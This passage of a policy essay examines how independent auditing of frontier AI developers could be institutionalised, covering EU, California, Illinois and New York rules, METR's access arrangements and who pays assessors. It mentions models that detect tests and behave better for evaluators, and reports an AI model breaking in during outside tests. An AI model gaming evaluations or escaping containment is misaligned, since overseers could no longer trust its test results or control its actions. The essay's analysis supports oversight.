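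An AI developer could deceive evaluators by giving them a safer version of its model. Brundage calls this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Frontier models also often detect signs that they may be in a test, so a model might behave better for an evaluator than for a customer. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this problem on Lawfare, along with AVERI's case for auditing whole companies instead of individual models.

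On this scale, METR's October review would probably fall at or below the bottom level, because METR read the company's account of its systems but did not examine the systems themselves. The team now inside Anthropic has access closer to the middle of the scale, but whether its work counts as a higher-level audit will depend on what it checks and for how long.

The levels describe how thorough an audit was, not what it found. If a developer advertised an AAL-3 audit, customers could easily mistake the number for a safety grade. Lloyd's Register's A1, by contrast, described the ship itself. As of December 2026, the levels were still a proposal, and neither the European code nor the state laws on frontier developers used them.

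### What laws and pledges require

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", mainly the most capable ones. The Act does not specify exactly how to meet these duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, and it tells providers they can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with the Act (European Commission, 2025).

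A developer that signs the chapter promises to test its models and to have independent external evaluators test them too. The evaluators must know the relevant subject, have experience of testing models and keep information secure, but they do not need a certificate. The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means developers could benefit from the shortage.

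The code also requires developers to give some outside researchers free access to a model after its release, including versions with fewer safeguards, and not to take legal action against them for good-faith testing. These are the most detailed access rules in any of the documents discussed here.

The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, but Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models, so a company that ignores the code now has to show another way that it meets its duties.

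American state law requires less. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors took part in evaluating each new frontier model, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives oversight to an office in the state department that supervises banks and insurers.

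The newest commitment is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Developers who signed it promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds that this support will be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Elsewhere, the signatories commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. The text does not say who would decide whether an evaluator is qualified.

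| Document | What it asks of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Voluntary, but supported by duties the Commission can enforce |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of any outside assessment | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure on similar lines | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
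| Paris Call | Support for outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Signed by nine governments and nine companies; not enforceable |

Government.nl lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed the Paris Call, but not Google or Meta. Neither the United States nor China signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacks enforcement power.

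The phrase about existing practices may matter more than the lack of penalties. A developer that chooses its evaluators and edits their reports can sign the Paris Call and keep doing both. If later laws copy the phrase, terms that two organisations negotiated for a single review could become the norm.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have serious reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic says some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who sees an unreleased model also learns what it can do and roughly when it will come out. Outside testing also takes up engineers' time. Anthropic said its early work with METR had needed significant scientific and engineering support.

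Evaluators can also lose secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses.

Outside tests can cause the harm they are meant to detect. All four break-ins that Anthropic reported in 2026 happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The British institute's tests of Mythos 5 also affected real organisations. Before handing over a version of a model without safeguards, a developer can now reasonably ask how the evaluator will contain it.

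METR protects developers' secrets by restricting what its own staff know. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename even inside METR. As a result, fewer colleagues can check the researchers' work.

METR also asks developers to justify what they withhold. In March 2026 it received a version of an Anthropic report that included five passages missing from the public one, and METR (2026) assessed those redactions against four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot study of four companies earlier that year, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This approach lets developers keep information confidential but makes it hard for them to hide that the information affects the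 result.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that private access is not enough and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Without an agreed standard to check against, an evaluator's report is an expert opinion that few other people can test. Cotra wants companies to publish more evidence so that other researchers can help develop the standards.

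This is a strong argument for publishing whatever is safe to publish, but private access is still needed. Some of the most important evidence, such as the examples behind METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, might help someone evade that monitoring if published.

### Law, contract and habit

New York City's law requires a yearly audit, defines independence and sets a formula, and the city council would have to vote to change the basic duty. The European code is easier to revise, but a signatory that ignores it risks trouble with the Commission. Most of the terms on which outsiders examine frontier models have much weaker backing.

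| Practice | What it rests on | Who could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly bias audits of hiring tools in New York City | Law | The city council |
| Outside evaluation of the riskiest models in Europe | A voluntary code linked to the AI Act | A developer, if it can comply another way |
| A developer's right to edit a METR review | An agreement for each project | The two organisations |
| Employee-like access for METR | An agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic |
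| METR's refusal of developers' money | METR's own policy | METR |
| Developers choosing who evaluates them | Habit | Any developer, or a legislature |
| Hiring evaluators from developers and safety nonprofits | Habit | Evaluators, once they can recruit elsewhere |

At least some of the agreements are legal contracts. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) reports advising METR on negotiating the agreements for its study of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A contract can protect an evaluator's right to publish, but it binds only the companies that sign it, and only while it lasts.

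Promises to use outside evaluators are also spreading faster than rules for those evaluators. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in September 2026, it and other companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Keeping this pledge will take many more evaluators than METR's few dozen staff. Some companies are already turning to consulting firms, which are used to taking payment from the companies they assess.

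## Which founding decisions in AI assurance matter most

In the White House accord of September 2026, developers promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules, but the gap matters to anyone who relies on the audit results.

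American states have begun to regulate frontier AI. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent third party audit their compliance with its safety law every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A critic in CPA Practice Advisor's *Column* (2026) complains that the profession the statute describes does not exist.

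California instead began by regulating the auditors. Under the act reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may sell "covered" AI audits from 2029. These audits check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A companion act, SB 813, lets a state agency designate assessors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". Neither act requires developers to hire an auditor or assessor. Virginia is studying licences for AI auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill early in 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

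### The ranking

The table ranks six decisions by what it took to undo their closest historical counterparts. How long a rule lasted would be a misleading measure on its own, since some rules last only because nobody challenges them.

| Rank | Decision | Closest counterpart | How long it lasted | What it took to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Who selects and pays the assessor | Listed companies choosing and paying their auditors | 93 years so far | Two scandals moved the choice to a committee of directors, but the company still pays |
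| 2 | How to revise technical standards | The 1968 workplace exposure limits | 55 years so far as law | A separate rulemaking for each substance; a general update failed in court |
| 3 | Who sits on the body that sets entry and discipline | American accountants writing the standards for listed-company audits | 63 years | Enron and WorldCom |
| 4 | Which older credentials to require | 150 hours of college study for accountants | 42 years | A shortage of recruits |
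| 5 | What assessors can see and publish | Credit ratings for subscribers only | About 60 years | Agencies changed it themselves once borrowers paid |
| 6 | Whether to exempt existing practitioners | The actuaries' and New York accountants' waivers | 2 to 5 years | A closing date, then retirement |

Each row depends on one or two cases, so the order is rough. The third and fourth decisions could easily swap places, and the fifth has the weakest parallel. An exemption without a closing date would rank much higher, since the English chartered accountants still had theirs thirty years after their charter. The first place is the most secure because ship classification, credit rating and company auditing have all kept client-pays arrangements, and the Gujarat experiment provides good evidence that they can distort results.

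Research on AI audits has also moved towards questions of institutional design. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits were unlikely to hold AI developers to account without sustained attention to how the surrounding institutions are designed.

### Who selects and pays the assessor

California has accepted that companies may pay their own assessors. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated assessor may charge the company market rates, provided that no payment depends on the result. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. These rules prevent the most direct way to buy a favorable result, but a disappointed client can still hire a different assessor the next year.

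The main alternative is for a public body to keep a list of qualified assessors, assign one to each developer for perhaps three years, and pay it from a levy on all developers. Two published proposals include parts of this arrangement. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under Anthropic's plan, however, developers would still engage their own evaluators. Brundage and his co-authors want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. At the third of their four assurance levels, someone other than the company must pay.

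They also estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. The continuous work at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer just above the Illinois threshold would spend about 0.2 per cent of its revenue on a $1 million audit, so money is probably not the main obstacle to a pool. Matching assessors with developers is harder, because few assessors have the right specialists. A developer would also have to show its secrets to people it had not chosen.

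Desai's milder proposal is that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they start and that someone independent review the quality of their work. Disclosure takes little effort, but it is a weak remedy by itself. The public could find out what Enron paid Arthur Andersen, and the audits were still bad.

The prospect of a job at the audited company may also influence assessors. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final act only forbids them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, although it still requires a 12-month gap before a company's former employees can audit it. Brundage et al. want a cooling-off period in both directions. That would shrink an already small supply of evaluators, but a public body could start with a few months and lengthen the period as more people enter the field.

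The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so the state has time to try assigning auditors to a few developers, as Congress could have done with bond ratings in 2010.

### How to revise technical standards

The June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have created a commission to write standards for AI audits and review them at least once a year. An Assembly committee changed "at least annually" to "regularly" so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing standards as it wrote more of them. The final act replaces the commission with an agency but keeps "regularly", and without a set date it is hard to show that the agency is late with a review.

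Legislators could instead give each standard an expiry date. A standard adopted in January 2028 might lapse in July 2029 unless the agency renewed it. Anyone who wanted to keep the old version would then have to get it renewed, whereas OSHA's exposure limits stay in force until someone gets them changed.

Expiry dates create work for staff, and a busy agency may renew everything without reading it. A standard could also lapse with nothing to replace it, leaving companies unsure what to do. Allowing a single short extension would reduce that risk, though the agency would then be tempted to extend again.

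So far, proposals for expiry mostly concern findings. Brundage et al. say that an audit's conclusions should expire automatically when a key assumption behind them no longer holds. The AI Underwriting Company and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, already sell something similar. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on their joint offering in October, and Desai notes that it includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

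Industry groups would rather leave standards to international bodies. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed AB 1405 partly for this reason. On SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. International committees bring in far more experts, but the Chamber itself says they work "over many years", and AI models change much faster than that.

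AB 1405 takes a useful middle course by requiring auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, without naming an edition. An auditor can therefore adopt a better standard without a new law. The drawback is that bodies already selling established standards will most easily get them counted as widely recognised.

### Who sits on the board

The commission proposed in SB 813 lasted only as long as the bill was under debate, but the argument over its seven seats shows what each group wanted. The June draft gave one seat each to the Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board. The governor would have filled the other five, with two seats for AI businesses and one each for an academic, civil society and workers.

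Encode, a campaign group, objected to the governor's power over appointments, and the committee gave two of them to the legislature. The committee also changed the seat meant for the accountancy board's president, a regulator. It would now go to a practising accountant with experience of providing assurance for AI and other technology, who might sell the audits. Two other seats were for AI businesses, so three of the seven members would have had a commercial interest in the rules.

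The final act gives the decisions to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies under assessment are guaranteed a chance to give their views but cannot vote. Practising auditors cannot vote either, and the agency can consult them but does not have to include them in the groups. The first members of older professions rarely had so little formal control.

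A board with practitioners in the minority is a compromise between this arrangement and self-regulation. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, reserves two of its five seats for accountants. Brundage and his co-authors propose an "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB's model. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a board would cost more than a committee of volunteers. California expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the register alone, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Outsiders may also defer to the practitioners on technical questions, so the board would need its own expert staff.

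California has divided the discipline of auditors between two bodies. The agency can investigate most auditors and remove them from the register. If it finds that a licensed accountant has broken the rules, it must pass the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. An accountant and an engineer who made the same mistake on the same audit could therefore have their cases decided by different bodies.

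### Which older credentials to require

AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to ensure that each audit team collectively has the necessary knowledge and skills, but it does not require a degree, an examination or any earlier credential. This suits AI assurance well because, as Desai points out, neither a technical nor an auditing background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

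The act still gives accountants special treatment. It treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and largely does the same for its rules on audit reports. This is defensible, since accountants already follow detailed rules that an engineer may never have read. But the AICPA, a private body, can now change what California's AI audit law requires of accountants by changing its own code.

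CalCPA, which represents California's accountants, argues in its lobbying paper *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026) that the state "doesn't need to create a new trust model" because accountants already have one. The paper urges legislators to keep out providers that lack comparable independence, standards and oversight. ICAEW, CalCPA's counterpart in England and Wales, is more cautious. Its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) says an existing international standard for assurance work can apply to AI, but accepts that people disagree about whether it is enough.

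Where a state or a buyer does want individual credentials, it could accept either an older qualification or a practical test as equal routes. The test might be to audit a model in which the examiners had planted faults. It would be expensive to build and would need new faults every year, because candidates would soon learn the old ones. Still, it would admit the engineer whom ISACA's entry rule excludes. Both routes could fit within the accreditation programme that Brundage and his co-authors propose, which has several tiers and endorsements for specialisms.

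### What assessors can see and publish

The Illinois act gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need. It also sets rules for keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full reports, but the public gets only a high-level summary published by the developer. California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company but does not require anyone to publish it. The report must list the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's access.

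Legislators could give assessors a right to publish their own conclusions and to say what a developer refused to show them. Under Anthropic's June framework, which comes close to this, an evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, then publish a review. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's conduct. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommended that the law require disclosure of the key findings of AI audits, so that other experts could check them.

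Brundage and his co-authors add a sanction from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is hiding. They also propose that an independent mediator settle disputes quickly. Without the sanction, a developer could gain by withholding its most damaging evidence.

Most of the burden is security, since auditors may need to work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Researchers have tested ways for an assessor and a developer to keep their secrets from each other during an evaluation, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use. *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies* reports critics' objection that the state would force companies to share sensitive information with outsiders before the country has recognised standards for AI audits. Legislators responded by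 adding protections for proprietary data.

### Whether to exempt existing practitioners

California's register has no examination, so nobody needs an exemption yet. Any auditor who pays the fee, describes its methods and meets the conduct rules can presumably join in 2029. If the state later adds an examination, those auditors will already have clients and years of practice, which will give them a strong case for skipping it. An open register can therefore create a founding cohort before anyone decides how to treat its members.

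Provisional admission would deal with this at the start. Existing practitioners could register for three years, then have to pass the same assessment as newcomers. The law should set this rule before the first person registers, since people who already hold a permanent place will fight to keep it. Some good practitioners would leave rather than take the test, which could do harm while they are scarce. A practical assessment based on recent audits would burden them less than a written exam, and it would fit Shavell's argument that retraining experienced people often costs more than it is worth.

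None of the three states has adopted this. Virginia could do so most easily because it has yet to write its licensing bill. Practitioners may welcome a real test. A working auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper competitors who do poor work. This is also the usual argument for social closure, and we can tell only from the test's content whether it excludes bad auditors or just newcomers.

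### A profession now, or later?

Supporters of acting now say that buyers cannot tell good assessors from bad ones. In Britain, BCS backs a profession with a code of ethics and certification. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told California's legislators that there were "no reliable standards for who is qualified" to test advanced AI. Illinois will require developers to hire assessors in 2028, whether or not a profession exists by then.

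The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to do the work well. The Business Software Alliance argued in August 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of conduct and enough resources. Its members include companies that would have to pay for the audits, which gives it a reason to object, but independent evidence supports its doubts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. People writing an examination now would have to choose among methods that hardly anyone has tried.

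The British government has taken advice on this question before. Its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, and published the results in CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023):

1. The right form of certification depends on the regulation, markets and standards around it.
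2. Reliable certification needs a broad community behind it.
3. Schemes have to balance flexibility and robustness.
4. The effective ones are adaptable, transparent and compatible with others.
5. They draw on a wide range of stakeholders.
6. Continual monitoring and evaluation help to manage complexity.

On the first lesson, CDEI found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a system to mature, but it advised discussing certification early so that the certificate and the standards could develop together. The international standard for managing AI was still awaiting approval when CDEI wrote. Companies can now obtain certificates against it.

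Waiting would not prevent large audit firms from taking over the field, which other people worry about. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", American accountants' term for their own rules, and the large accounting firms already have the staff and the clients. CalCPA warns against moving too quickly and against admitting providers without comparable standards. Following both warnings would leave accountants with most of the work.

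Acting quickly could also favour large firms through the fees it imposes. AB 1405 lets California charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the register. If that cost were $5 million a year and 100 auditors joined, the fee could reach $50,000 each. A global accounting firm could easily afford that, but a three-person testing company might decide not to register. The final register may cost less than the early estimate, and the state could base fees on revenue or pay part of the cost itself.

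Legislators can resolve much of this dispute by treating the decisions separately. They can decide who pays the assessor, who sits on the board and who may publish the results before the science of testing is settled, and two of these decisions are among the three hardest to reverse. Examinations and technical standards depend on the science, so they should start small and carry expiry dates. The UK government's roadmap takes almost the opposite order, starting with ethics and skills and leaving out payment.

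### Where AI differs from the older cases

Fast change in AI should weaken the hold of any first syllabus, but it makes locking a standard into law more harmful. AI methods become outdated within months, and Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This leaves less time for textbooks and habits to build up around a syllabus. Legislatures, however, do not work faster because the technology does, so the same delay in updating a law leaves its standard further out of date. A ten-year-old exposure limit may still protect workers fairly well, but a ten-year-old test for dangerous AI would be almost useless.

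On balance, having a few developers as the main clients strengthens lock-in. Losing one of a dozen clients could ruin a specialist evaluator, while an accounting firm with hundreds of listed clients can survive losing one. A few developers can also agree more easily on terms that suit them. But concentration can speed up reform too. Anthropic changed METR's access with one announcement, and a levy would have to cover only a handful of companies. If most large developers wanted a pool, they could set one up much faster than thousands of listed companies could change how they hire auditors.

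Governments have become involved in AI assurance unusually early. Edinburgh's accountants had a mature community twenty years before they received their charter, whereas California wrote its register before many AI auditors existed. Early government involvement gives the founders less control, because officials will decide who enters the profession, and it strengthens any rule written into statute. Legislators can still change their minds before a law takes effect. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes, for example, that the European Union decided in June 2026 to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

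Several governments are also acting at once. TechNet, a trade association, told California's legislators that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar but distinct schemes, and warned of conflicting rules. Such conflicts would burden developers, but the differences would also let researchers compare results, as they did with the 150-hour rule. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would license auditors nationally and require verification twice a year. If Congress passed it before the states had any results, researchers would lose much of that evidence.

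AI systems already do part of the assessment, which has no parallel in the older cases. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents, far more than people could read. Brundage and his co-authors expect automation to lower the cost of audits, and suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for an auditor to see directly. Automation should also weaken the kind of lock-in that David found in typewriters, because an audit firm can replace its software much faster than it can retrain its staff.

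However, the software may come from the company under audit, or from one of its few competitors. *Who Audits Whom* asks whether testers share the "substrate" of the system they test, roughly its underlying technology. A model that checks a closely related one may miss the faults they share. The paper notes that the international standard for certifiers of AI management systems and New York City's definition of an independent auditor both cover impartiality but not this problem. An assessor that builds its methods around one developer's model would also find it expensive to switch, so it could come to depend on a supplier instead of a client. Requiring every audit report to name the models used to produce it would cost almost nothing, and AB 1405 lets California's agency add such a rule by regulation.
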